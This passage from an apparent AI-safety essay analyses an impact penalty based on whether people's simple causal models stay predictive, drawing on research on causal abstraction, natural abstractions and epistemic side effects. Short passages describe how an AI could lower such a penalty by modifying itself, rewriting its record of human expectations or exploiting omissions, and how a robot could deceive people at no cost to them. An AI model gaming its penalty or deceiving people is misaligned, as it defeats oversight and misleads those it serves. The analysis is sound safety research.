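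| Simple model | Fitted to | Error in tests that include lockdowns | Error in tests without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | Simulations with lockdowns | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Standard epidemic equations | Simulations without | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| Neural network | Simulations with lockdowns | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Neural network | Simulations without | 49.4 | 2.9 |
| Equations and network combined | Simulations with lockdowns | 3.4 | 3.6 |
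| Equations and network combined | Simulations without | 18.5 | 2.5 |

The models trained without lockdowns looked better in tests that had no lockdowns. But in one example with a lockdown, such a model predicted that the lockdown would temporarily increase infections. If an AI damaged people's understanding of lockdowns in a similar way, a penalty based only on tests of ordinary weeks would not reflect the damage.

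Choosing a map between two models by testing every possible intervention can make the map worse for a particular question. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas looked for the map that would make a large and a small model of lung cancer agree best on how the environment affects the risk. When they chose the map using a broad set of interventions, the models' probabilities of cancer differed by about 0.25 on average. With a set chosen for the question, the difference was about 0.15. The broad set produced a compromise among many interventions, most of which were irrelevant to the question.

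This is a reason for the criterion to test what people actually do with their models. But it should also cover plans that people rarely carry out and badly need to work, such as evacuating a building.

### Averages and worst cases

An average can hide a failure of this kind. If evacuations have a weight of 1% and the escape plan stops working completely, the average error rises by only 0.01. A low average does limit the total weight of interventions with large errors. If the average is 0.05, interventions with an error of at least 0.5 can have at most a tenth of the total weight. Dyer and colleagues prove a looser bound of this type that can be estimated from samples.

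Using the worst-case error would protect the escape plan, but it works badly when a model already has a fault. If the valve on tank B is shut under the baseline, the rule is completely wrong in two of the nine states, so its worst-case error is already 1. If an AI then shut off tank A as well, the rule would fail in eight states and its average error would rise from 2/9 to 8/9, but the penalty would be zero because the worst-case error would still be 1.

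*Approximate Causal Abstraction* suggests measuring the probability that the error is at least some amount β, for people who worry about serious mistakes but don't mind small ones. Felekis and colleagues compromise differently, averaging over interventions but taking the worst case over outside conditions. A penalty that did this would protect rules that have to work under all outside conditions, such as any weather, without letting one odd intervention determine the whole penalty.

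### How far apart two predictions are

Dyer and colleagues measure distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. Suppose an AI changes the buses so that only 80% run on time. The divergence is 0.14 for a passenger who expected 95%, 0.88 for one who expected 99.9%, and infinite for one who was certain that every bus would be on time. The simple difference in probability is 0.15 for the first passenger and about 0.20 for the other two.

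Armstrong and Levinstein rejected the divergence because it is infinite in their setup, where the AI is certainly on in one world and certainly off in the other. People's rules of thumb often allow no exceptions, so the criterion would have the same problem. Zennaro and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which has an upper limit.

A related measure, cross-entropy, is the divergence plus the unpredictability of the actual results. If the household has learned that a total of 1 now makes the tap run half the time, the divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is one bit. The cross-entropy was zero when the tap was fully predictable. A penalty based on cross-entropy would therefore count the loss of a useful rule even after people had learned the new odds. It would also penalize an AI for introducing harmless randomness.

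A model can also be consistent without being useful. Zennaro and colleagues give the example of a model with only one state, which has zero error because it predicts nothing, while a more useful model of smoking and health has an error of about 0.385. Similarly, the criterion gives little protection to someone whose expectations are too vague to be wrong.

Zennaro and colleagues therefore also measured information loss, the detail that disappears when one works out a result in the simple model and translates it back. They used each measure to choose among candidate versions of the smoking model, then compared the probabilities for predicting a broad health index and for supplying the detailed health variables needed to predict car accidents.

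| Measure used to choose | Error for health index, without smoking / with smoking | Error for car accidents, without smoking / with smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency error | 0.007 / 0.000 | 0.423 / 0.425 |
| Information loss | 0.085 / 0.118 | 0.252 / 0.086 |

Each measure did better at the use it was designed for, so an evaluator has to know what people do with a prediction. Residents who want a shower only need to know whether the tap will run, but a plumber may use the total to work out how much water is in each tank.

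Some prediction errors make no difference to anyone's plans. Wang, Fan and Huang tested this in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), using a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation, but only six affect the task. They added random errors to the agent's model, either mostly to the six numbers that matter or only to the six that don't. Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the agent reached its goal 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other.

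Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with error on the six relevant numbers. Small errors in position did no harm, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. But which numbers mattered depended on the task. In a second task, which of two goals was safe depended on a color that had been irrelevant in the first.

These results suggest weighting each variable by how much an error in it would change how well people's plans work. Wang and colleagues could calculate these weights exactly in the grid. Outside a laboratory, anyone would have to estimate them from a learned model, and when Wang and colleagues tried this, they reported a negative result.

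### Time and weights

Some effects take time to appear, so a test right after the AI acts would miss them. A test of single steps can also understate the damage to a long plan. If a rule works 95% of the time and a plan relies on it ten times in a row, the plan works only about 60% of the time.

But over a long period, people also learn. If the evaluator compares the world in ten years with today's models, nearly every AI will seem to have broken something, even if people would have relearned it in a week. The evaluator can instead add up the errors over time while letting the simulated people update their models. Suppose the household needs two days to notice that the tap has been raised, but 20 days to discover that only tank A counts once the valve is closed. With an average error of 2/9 per day until then, the total error is 4/9 for the raised tap and 40/9 for the closed valve. This ranking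 is more sensible, and abstraction error alone did not produce it. However, the AI now also has to predict how people learn.

The weights w_j determine how much each model counts, so choosing them depends partly on whose models deserve protection. If every passenger with the same timetable counts separately, a city's timetable outweighs a village's by a factor of thousands. The weights also affect the size of the penalty. If they add up to 1 and no distance is greater than 1, the penalty stays between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, adding more models to the list makes the AI more cautious even if nothing else changes, and the designer has to choose μ again.

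### Computing the penalty

To compute the penalty, an AI would need a detailed model of the world, the simple models that people use, and the maps between them. Dyer and colleagues assume that τ is known, because policymakers can usually say which broad quantities interest them, such as the unemployment rate. The map ω is harder to specify, because people rarely spell out what counts as carrying out a plan. Felekis and colleagues deliberately matched some detailed interventions to the wrong coarse ones, and their robust maps still worked despite some of these mistakes. Such robustness helps an AI learn a usable τ, but it doesn't help it work out which plan a person had in mind.

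The AI could run two copies of its world model, one under the policy it is considering and one under the baseline. In each copy, it would simulate a person carrying out a plan, describe the result coarsely and compare it with the prediction from that person's model. After enough repetitions, it would average the errors in each copy, subtract the baseline average from the policy average and add up the weighted increases.

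The number of tests grows quickly with the number of coarse variables. Zennaro and colleagues consider every pair of separate groups of these variables, intervening on one group and observing the other. They estimate that n variables give roughly 4^n pairs. Excluding empty or overlapping groups leaves 57,002 pairs for ten variables and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Testing each variable only against its direct causes avoids most of these tests, because it takes at most one pair per variable.

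Even then, with 100 human models, 30 interventions for each and 100 random runs per intervention, the AI would need 600,000 simulations to compare a single policy with the baseline.

Using too few runs would bias the penalty upward as well as make it imprecise. Suppose a rule fails 10% of the time in both worlds, and the AI estimates each rate from 100 independent runs. By chance, the estimate for its own policy will often be higher. The formula penalizes these cases and treats the opposite ones as zero, so the average penalty is about 0.017 instead of zero. Over 100 models with a weight of 1 each, this adds up to 1.7, more than the penalty for ruining one model completely. Using the same random events in both copies reduces the problem, but only as long as the AI's actions don't make chaotic processes unfold differently.

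### Where the simulation goes wrong

An AI might be able to build a detailed model of a society by combining models of its parts. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) gives the example of two models of a forest. One covers people, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and the other covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Schooltink and Zennaro translated both into the same coarse variables and combined their simulated data. This improved their estimate of how deer and squirrel numbers are related. Its divergence from the truth was 0.22, compared with 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate data sets. But several models of the whole can agree with all the partial ones. For example, neither data set covers both hunters and predators, so an AI would have to fill that gap with assumptions.

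A more basic difficulty is that a model can predict the world well without predicting what difference an action makes. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) tested learned models by slightly changing an agent's actions. In some cases, the models' predictions of a change's effect were less accurate than a prediction of no effect. One type of model that did well overall did poorly at predicting a single step on one task, probably because it exaggerated the effects of small changes. The penalty consists entirely of differences between two simulated worlds, so errors like these would directly affect it.

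Errors in the world model could also be hard to notice. *Do-JEPA* (2026) warns that if an action affects few of the test cases, the unaffected cases dominate the average. Most of an AI's actions will not affect most human rules. A world model that always predicted "no effect" could therefore get a good average score, and an AI that relied on it would never receive a penalty.

The AI also calculates the penalty with its own estimates, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what happens if it modifies itself. They aren't fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should want its later versions to keep that commitment. A carelessly defined penalty might, for instance, depend on how the AI processes its inputs, and the AI could then lower the penalty by changing the processing. With the predictability criterion, it could lower the penalty by changing its record of what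 people expect.

Finally, Armstrong and Levinstein point out that many AIs could have a large impact together even if each has a small one. On Freelancer.com, for example, one more AI-written application letter hardly changes what employers can learn from letters, so an AI that compared the world with and without its own letter would find almost no increase in error. It would find the whole increase if it instead used a world in which none of the AIs wrote letters for comparison, but the designers would then have to decide how to divide the penalty among the AIs.

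## Which people's models count

The penalty in the previous section adds up damage over a list of human models, so somebody has to decide which models to include. One model per person would be too few, because people seem to build different simplified models for different purposes. A longer list has other problems, because people's models contradict one another, some are already wrong, and most will change.

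### What people leave out

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues studied how people decide what to ignore. Participants moved a blue dot through an on-screen maze to reach a goal. Each maze had fixed black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles, all in plain view. The start, the goal and the obstacles changed every time, so participants had to plan a new route.

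Ho and colleagues first worked out what an ideal planner with limited attention would do. This planner picks a set of obstacles, c, plans a route as if the others did not exist, and then follows the route in the real maze. The value of the simplified model is:

V(c) = U(plan made with c) − number of obstacles in c

U is the plan's score in the real maze, which drops by 1 point with each step. An obstacle is therefore worth considering only if doing so saves more than one step.

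In the first experiment, 161 people completed 12 mazes each and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that the ideal planner would consider. Such reports may be unreliable, so 78 other people took a memory test in which they saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. Some of the obstacles in these mazes affected the choice of route but lay far from the best route. The ideal planner also predicted which obstacles people remembered.

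People might remember these obstacles just from looking at the maze or moving through it. To check, Ho and colleagues showed 88 people the same pictures during an unrelated task and had 80 others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. Neither group had to plan, and their answers did not fully explain the planners' answers. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants pointed at them with the mouse, and the ideal planner predicted which ones they uncovered. The experiments don't explain how people find a good simplification without first considering everything.

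In *Learning what matters*, Shin and Gerstenberg (2023) tested whether the causal rules people learn also depend on their task. In the first experiment, participants saw a dark or light cube or cylinder on a machine and guessed whether the machine was on. For some participants only the object's shape mattered, and for others only its color. After 16 guesses, participants got a surprise question about which object they had just seen. When shape mattered, people who answered wrongly tended to choose an object with the right shape and the wrong color. This tendency was statistically significant among people who got no feedback on their last guess, but fell just short of significance among those who did. People who had made only two guesses showed no clear tendency and remembered the object better.

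In the second experiment, a block slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions. Participants predicted whether it would cross a finish line between the second and third positions. After 16 rounds, Shin and Gerstenberg asked participants without warning exactly where each block would stop. When the right answer was position 2 or 3, an estimated 90% of the wrong answers were on the correct side of the line. The same tendency appeared after only four rounds, at 73%, although Shin and Gerstenberg had predicted it wouldn't.

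For another group, they moved the finish line to between positions 3 and 4. When people in this group misjudged a block that stopped at position 2, they more often chose position 3, whereas earlier participants had tended to choose position 1. The blocks moved as before, so the difference came from the question people were trying to answer.

This is good evidence that simplification depends on the goal. It is less direct evidence that one person holds many models, because Ho and colleagues never gave anyone the same maze with two different goals. But their participants simplified 12 mazes in a row, and there is no obvious reason a person couldn't simplify one scene in two ways.

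Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people also build new causal models on the spot when they meet an unfamiliar situation. If so, nobody could write the whole list in advance. An evaluator could instead sample the things people try to do, work out what model a person would use for each, and measure how much worse the resulting plans are, which is the change in U in the formula above. Suppose one resident of the house with two tanks wants a shower and pours a unit of water into one of the two empty tanks at random. Once the AI closes the valve on tank B, this plan works only half the time. Another resident, who carries water to the garden by bucket, loses nothing.

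Protecting only the models in use would leave out details that people may need later. Shin and Gerstenberg's participants watched each clip four times but often misplaced the block, because its exact position had not mattered. If the finish line had moved, they would have needed to know that position.

### Disagreement, error and discovery

Experts and laypeople can describe the same thing differently without either being wrong, and an AI could protect the accuracy of both descriptions. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview with an independent alignment researcher, Daniel Filan brings up whales, which some biblical texts seem to treat as fish. Wentworth replies that whales share properties with both fish and mammals. Comparing them with fish is more useful for understanding their body shape, and comparing them with mammals for understanding their metabolism or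 genes.

Other disagreements are about what will happen. The penalty handles these fairly well because it compares each model's error with that model's own error under the baseline, so nobody has to settle who is right. A plumber who tracks both tanks and the valve predicts the tap correctly before and after the AI closes the valve. The residents track only the total, so after the valve closes they are wrong in two of the nine states. The penalty counts their loss of accuracy, and the plumber's correct predictions do not offset it. If the list contained only experts' models, the penalty would not limit how complicated the AI could make the house, as long as a plumber could still understand it.

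Some models are wrong before the AI does anything. Lange and Kording note that people sometimes misattribute causes to get a workable model. Suppose a lodger mistakenly believes that only tank A feeds the tap. With the valve open, the lodger's rule fails in the two states where only tank B has water. Closing the valve makes the rule correct in all nine states. The formula gives the AI no credit for closing it, which seems right, since the other residents wouldn't want the AI to alter their plumbing to fit the lodger's mistake.

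A worse problem is that people who are already wrong most of the time have little accuracy left to lose. The penalty therefore does the least to prevent damage in matters people understand least. Removing inaccurate models from the list would leave these people with no protection.

People's models also improve, and a penalty that protected today's models forever would discourage discoveries that change the world. If an AI develops a drug that makes a fatal disease mild, doctors' estimates of how long patients will live become wrong, as do insurers' tables, and the AI is penalized. An AI would receive no penalty for a discovery that only improves people's understanding. For example, learning to read genetic code let biologists work out much more reliably how animals are related, but it didn't change the animals, so the old rules about them predict as well as before.

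Letting the simulated people update their models, as in the previous section, limits the penalty to the time they need to relearn. But the evaluator then has to judge whether the new models are as useful as the old ones, which is difficult if they have no variables in common. This comparison would be easier if experts, laypeople and AIs all used some concepts that stayed the same when the models were updated.

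### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to think such concepts exist. An abstraction here is a short summary of a system, such as the temperature of a gas.

Things directly affect only what is near them, so information about a gas in a box can reach a distant observer only through everything in between. If we picture a series of nested shells around the box, a fact about the gas has to pass through every shell, and noise can distort it at each one. If each shell passed on a yes-or-no fact correctly 99% of the time (an invented figure), the message would be right about 91% of the time after 10 shells and about 57% of the time after 100, which is little better than a coin toss. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" generalizes this. Over a long distance, only information that is passed along almost perfectly survives.

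Most details of a system have no noticeable effect far away, so a short summary contains nearly everything about it that matters there. A water bottle consists of an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

In a large world, most things an agent might want to influence are far away, and it can influence them only through information that reaches them. Very different agents would therefore have reason to track the same summaries of that information. People are agents too, so most human concepts should be among these summaries. Wentworth adds that science could not work as it does unless short summaries were often sufficient.

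The theorem covers only the physical part of this argument. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge and could not handle mathematical concepts. He also acknowledged that people might sometimes miss the natural concept. But if the hypothesis is mostly right, an AI could find many of the variables in people's models by studying the world, and the choice of whose models to start from would matter less.

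*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a related result about when one agent's concepts translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that someone who knows its value can learn nothing more about one from the other. Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever variable he uses, exactly when anyone could also work out Alice's from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is one, because anyone can work it out from any chunk of the gas and, once they know it, can learn nothing more about one chunk from another.

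No other variable works, because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so each of them has to determine Alice's. If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is also approximate.

While the valve in the house is open, "is there any water?" is a natural latent for the gauge and the tap. A person can answer the question by checking either one, and someone who already knows the answer learns nothing more about the gauge by looking at the tap. After the AI closes the valve, a dry tap no longer means that the tanks are empty, and no other variable meets both conditions. An AI applying the criterion could detect this damage without knowing what anyone in the house believes.

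But someone had to choose the gauge and the tap. People fill the two tanks independently, so nobody can work out the total from one tank, and the total is therefore not a natural latent for the tanks' contents. The residents track it because both tanks supply their tap.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. It may help when a new scientific theory keeps the successful predictions of the old one, but it is of little use when an expert and a layperson make different predictions. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some systems have no natural latent.

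### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers can test for convergence in neural networks by comparing how different networks represent the same things. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some learned from images and others from text. They called this the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence of convergence.

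*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Larger networks get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated, because having more dimensions and layers makes chance matches more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which caption went with which image and measuring the similarity that remained.

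The study compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. A common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. Another measure takes the ten images that a vision model represents as most similar to a given image, and counts how many of their captions are among the ten that the language model represents as most similar to the given image's caption. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models were therefore more consistent about which things are alike, but not about how far apart things are.

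*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found convergence in large-scale structure, but much less in exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such conflicts to differences in how strict the tests are. About 88% of the shared links in the large-scale structure joined nearest neighbors, so that test mostly repeated the local one. They also showed that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. With layers fixed in advance, overall similarity still rose with model size, so they consider global convergence an open question.

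Agreement about which things are alike would be useful for the criterion, because a coarse-grained model also groups similar situations together. But these studies compare networks with one another, and many of the networks learned from text and images that people produced. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against mistaking chance correlations for a shared picture of reality, and suggests studying what networks use their representations for.

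*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that convergence happens but explains it differently. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both had to swim fast, and learners may have similar concepts because they face similar data and similar pressures. Such agreement could disappear when conditions change. The essay's main example is image classifiers, which mostly label photos as people do. A change that people barely notice can make a classifier confident that a picture of an apple shows a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give the same answer at several resolutions, the changes that fooled them became ones people could recognize, such as a dark outline that helped turn a cloud into a mountain. A commenter replied that the pressures that matter most, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal.

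A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems with the same goals, one with a color camera and one with a black-and-white camera, and supposes that only the first has a concept of blue. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the second system hasn't made the observations needed to form the concept. But a layperson also hasn't made many of an expert's observations, so this defense makes the hypothesis less useful for deciding whose models to protect.

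The hypothesis could be consistent with the results of the experiments on people. Everyone in the maze experiments could see the obstacles as separate objects, and the goal determined which ones were worth planning around. Natural abstractions might likewise give people and AIs a shared vocabulary, while people's purposes determine which variables and rules need protection.

### Can the list be neutral about values?

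Impact measures were appealing partly because "low impact" might be simpler to define than "good", but Krakovna thinks a useful measure probably needs some information about what people care about. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all the weather a year later, which nobody would call a side effect. Deliberately sending a hurricane into an important city would be one, and he asked what distinguishes the two except that people care about the second. Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities would separate these cases, because nobody can foresee the wingbeat's effects, but it would not separate foreseeable changes that matter from those that don't.

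The predictability criterion gets some of this information from people's models, since people mostly track things that affect their plans, but it can't get all of it that way. Suppose a burglar knows that a family leaves its back door unlocked at night, and the family's AI starts locking it. The AI has made the burglar's accurate model wrong, just as the bus company's AI made the passengers' timetable wrong. Designers would leave the burglar off the list because they don't want the burglar's plan to work, which is a reason unrelated to accuracy.

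Krakovna doesn't think this makes impact measures pointless. She calls them "minimalistic value alignment", because a general rule against large impacts might be easier to specify than everything people want and could still prevent catastrophes. Information about human preferences could enter through the choice of variables that describe the world, as well as through the weights.

Rough information might be enough, partly because a penalty can be less accurate than a goal and still work. An AI pursues its goal as far as it can, so a small mistake in the goal can lead to very bad outcomes. A penalty only has to outweigh what the AI would gain by causing harm. Suppose an action earns 10 points and ruins models that a whole city relies on, which should carry a penalty of 1,000. If the designers set the weight 20 times too low, the penalty is still 50, and the AI does not take the action. If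 they set it too high, the AI is more cautious than it needs to be.

This works only if the city's models are on the list. A model the designers forgot has a weight of zero, and no safety margin makes up for that. The AI also searches for actions with high rewards and low penalties, so it will tend to find whatever the designers left out. The image classifiers had a similar weakness, since their labels matched people's for ordinary photos but not for pictures designed to fool them. The case for rough information is therefore strongest for large, easily recognized harms and for AIs that are not very good at finding exceptions.

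Wentworth, who sees a direct link between natural abstractions and attainable utility, thinks that telling an AI not to wreck the rest of the world is relatively tractable. He worries more about what such an AI could still do for people. If they asked it for an exotic material that took enormous energy to produce, it would make as little as possible. If they planned to build new industries with the material, it would have a reason to stop them, because new industries would have a large impact. Rough information about human values might be enough for an AI to recognize that ruining a city is bad, but it would need to know much more to tell which upheavals people want.

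## False beliefs as side effects, and what they cost

The predictability criterion would test a person's model by simulating what happens when the person acts on it. Klassen and colleagues built a robot that does something similar on a small scale, deciding where to put the dishes partly by predicting where somebody will look for them. Their research on epistemic side effects, or side effects on what people know and believe, is the most similar work to the criterion that has been developed in detail. The simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement learning, limits how much a person can lose by planning with a wrong model. The research and the lemma are both relevant when an AI has made someone's model wrong and could undo the change, tell the person about it, or keep the person from finding out.

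### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

An AI can cause a false belief by saying something untrue, or by doing something from which people draw the wrong conclusion. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a driver who is told by a passenger to turn right, assumes the passenger has checked for cyclists, and hits one. An AI can also change the world without telling anyone. People then lose knowledge because what they believe is no longer true, as when someone still expects cake after dinner but the cake is gone.

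Ignorance is a separate kind of epistemic side effect. If a robot puts someone's things away in unfamiliar places, the owner won't know where to look. A robot can also cause its own ignorance, as when it clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and loses track of where they land. One action can cause both a false belief and ignorance. If an AI changes someone's password, they have a false belief about it until they next try to log in, and after that they don't know what it is.

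The remaining kind is a true belief that does harm. Suppose Bob thinks the mall is closed but would be safe to visit if it were open. The mall is actually open, and there is a pandemic. When his virtual assistant tells him the mall is open, he goes there and gets infected. A penalty that simply counted false beliefs would favor telling him, since Bob now has one false belief instead of two.

Klassen and colleagues think epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because people can see and react to a broken vase but can't see what someone else believes.

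### Rewarding the robot for what a person can achieve

In their method, the robot acts first and a person acts afterward. The robot sees everything, while the person sees only part of the situation. The robot earns its usual reward at every step, and at the last step it also receives this:

γ × α₂ × E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the state the robot leaves behind, and h is everything the person has observed so far. V(h, s) is the total reward the person will get from then on. The robot doesn't know exactly what the person wants or how they will behave, so E averages over the possibilities. γ is the discount factor, and α₂ sets how much the person's reward counts.

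V depends on both h and s because the person's observations (h) determine what they do, and the state (s) determines the result. Suppose the robot has moved the dishes to the corner cupboard, but the person last saw them in the cupboard on the right. The person will look in the cupboard on the right and find nothing there. The same researchers' earlier method for physical side effects used only the state, so it assumed that the person would know where the dishes were.

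The extra reward also gives the robot credit for making improvements. To focus on harm, Klassen and colleagues suggest a cap, so that the robot gets no credit for leaving the person better off than they were at the start. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter cap for settings where people see everything. It applies separately to each thing people might want, before any averaging. Suppose a change would leave someone who wants dishes 4 points worse off and someone who wants utensils 4 points better off, and the robot considers both equally likely. The gain and the loss cancel out under the looser cap, but the stricter one ignores the gain, so the robot counts an average loss of 2 points.

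### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. The corner cupboard holds cooking utensils, and the right cupboard holds dishes. In experiments A, B and C, the robot needs both utensils and dishes to cook a meal, and can leave them in either cupboard afterward. The person then comes in for utensils or dishes, expecting everything to be in its original place. The robot and the person each lose 1 point for every action they take.

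A robot without the extra reward put everything in the corner cupboard because that was fastest. A second robot, which had the extra reward but assumed the person could see everything, put everything in the cupboard on the right, where such a person would have the shortest walk. The robot with the full method put each item back where it came from and lost 4 points by doing so.

In experiment A the person wanted the dishes, and in experiment B they wanted the utensils. Experiment C repeated A with a person who gave up after checking one cupboard, although the robot expected them to try the other.

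In experiment D, the floor was wet, and the person could know this only from a "Wet Floor" sign. If the robot took the direct route, it knocked the sign over, and the person then slipped. The robot with the full method gave up 2 points to go around the sign. The robot that assumed the person sees everything knocked the sign over, since such a person would notice the wet floor anyway.

In experiment E, if the robot left a cupboard of expired food open, the person would see the food on the way to the fridge, eat it and get sick. The robot with the full method took an extra step to close the door.

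The table shows how many points the person lost because of what each robot did.

| Experiment | Full method | No extra reward | Extra reward, assuming the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B: wants utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: wants dishes, checks one cupboard | 0 | never finishes | 0 |
| D: wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E: expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In experiment C, the robot was wrong about how the person would search, but this did no harm because the dishes were back in their usual place.

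The weight α₂, which was 4.01 in all the experiments, also mattered. In A and B, leaving everything in the corner cupboard gave the person an even chance of losing 7 points, an average loss of 3.5. Multiplied by 4.01, this comes to about 14, far more than the 4 points the robot lost by putting everything back. With a weight of 1, the average loss would have counted as only 3.5, so the robot would not have put everything back.

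The predictability criterion would also count the harm in the first four experiments. In each, the robot could break a rule that the person relied on, such as "the dishes are on the right" or "the floor is dry unless there is a sign". The criterion would miss the harm in Experiment E, where the person comes to harm by learning something true. The food had expired before the robot arrived, so a rule such as "food in the cupboard is safe to eat" was already wrong, and opening the door didn't make it less accurate.

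These experiments demonstrate the idea in a very simple world. Actions had no random results, and a single person acted only after the robot had finished. The researchers also wrote the person's possible policies by hand. A real robot would have to learn them, perhaps with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) suggests that the robot could instead generate many goals a person might have and learn a policy for each. This assumes that the person can do the same things as the robot, and that the robot knows what the person can see.

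The reward also doesn't represent beliefs, only what people gain or lose by acting on them. It therefore can't easily handle a person whose goal is to find something out. It has no direct penalty for false beliefs, so the robot may deceive a person whenever the person loses nothing by acting on the false belief. Klassen and colleagues note that people might object to false beliefs even when they do no other harm, though not to all of them, since parents tell their children about the tooth fairy.

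### Planning with preferences about beliefs

A later paper, *Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023), represents beliefs directly. It uses an automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and adds weighted preferences about beliefs, which a plan should satisfy if possible. For instance, the goal might be to move an object to the kitchen, with a preference that Bob know where it is and Alice not.

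A designer can have four general types of preference about any agent and any statement: that the agent believes the statement correctly, believes it wrongly, considers it possible, or believes it whether or not it is true. The planner judges truth by its own beliefs, so a mistaken planner that tried to give everyone true beliefs would spread its mistake.

Klassen and colleagues proved that such a problem can be translated into an ordinary planning problem without changing which plans are best, so existing planning software can solve it. They tested this on puzzles in which agents move around and announce secrets, truthfully or not. In one puzzle with eight agents, the planner needed 4 steps when it only had to reach the goal. When 128 preferences for true beliefs were added, it found a 19-step plan that satisfied 63 of them. At most 64 could be satisfied together, because nobody can believe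 both a statement and its opposite. On a similar puzzle with a longer goal, the planner satisfied only 37 preferences before its search time ran out, although a better plan existed.

The planner could also spread falsehoods. When the preferences in the first puzzle were for false beliefs, it found a 16-step plan that satisfied 51. The 2022 paper had already warned that people could use techniques for avoiding harmful effects on beliefs to cause those effects instead.

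There has been little direct follow-up. As of January 2026, Klassen's list of publications included no paper on epistemic side effects after 2023. The 2024 paper by Alamdari and colleagues covers people's well-being and what they are able to do, but not their beliefs. One of its examples is relevant to any penalty that weights people differently. An AI on its way to an exit tramples Alice's flowers if it gives her no weight, and walks around them if it gives her a weight of 1. If it gives her a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third person, Bob, to take the longer path too.

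*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined a penalty on side effects with a reward for helping others, but tested only physical effects. The agent could smash large vats, one of which had a person trapped inside. In the basic version of the test, an agent with only the penalty rescued the person 0.3% of the time, because it avoided breaking the vat. Adding the reward for helping raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

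### The simulation lemma

In experiment A, the person lost 7 points because of a wrong belief about one cupboard. The simulation lemma gives a general upper limit on such losses for a person whose model gives slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next.

Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the person knows these rewards. With a discount factor of γ, the total value of a plan is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Total variation measures the error in the model as the largest difference between the true probability of any event and the model's probability. Suppose this difference is at most ε for every state and action.

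V(s) is the true value of following a certain plan from state s, and V̂(s) is its value according to the model. P and P̂ are the true probabilities of the next state and those in the model. Each value is the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other, and splitting the result into two sums, gives:

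V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum with P − P̂ is the error from the coming step. The model assigns at most ε of the probability to the wrong states, and two states can differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this part is at most γε/(1 − γ). The rest is error from later steps. If Δ is the largest error in any state, this part is at most γΔ. Therefore:

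Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ

Solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, this is 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. If a model's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point, its estimate of a plan's value can still be off by up to 0.9 out of a possible 10.

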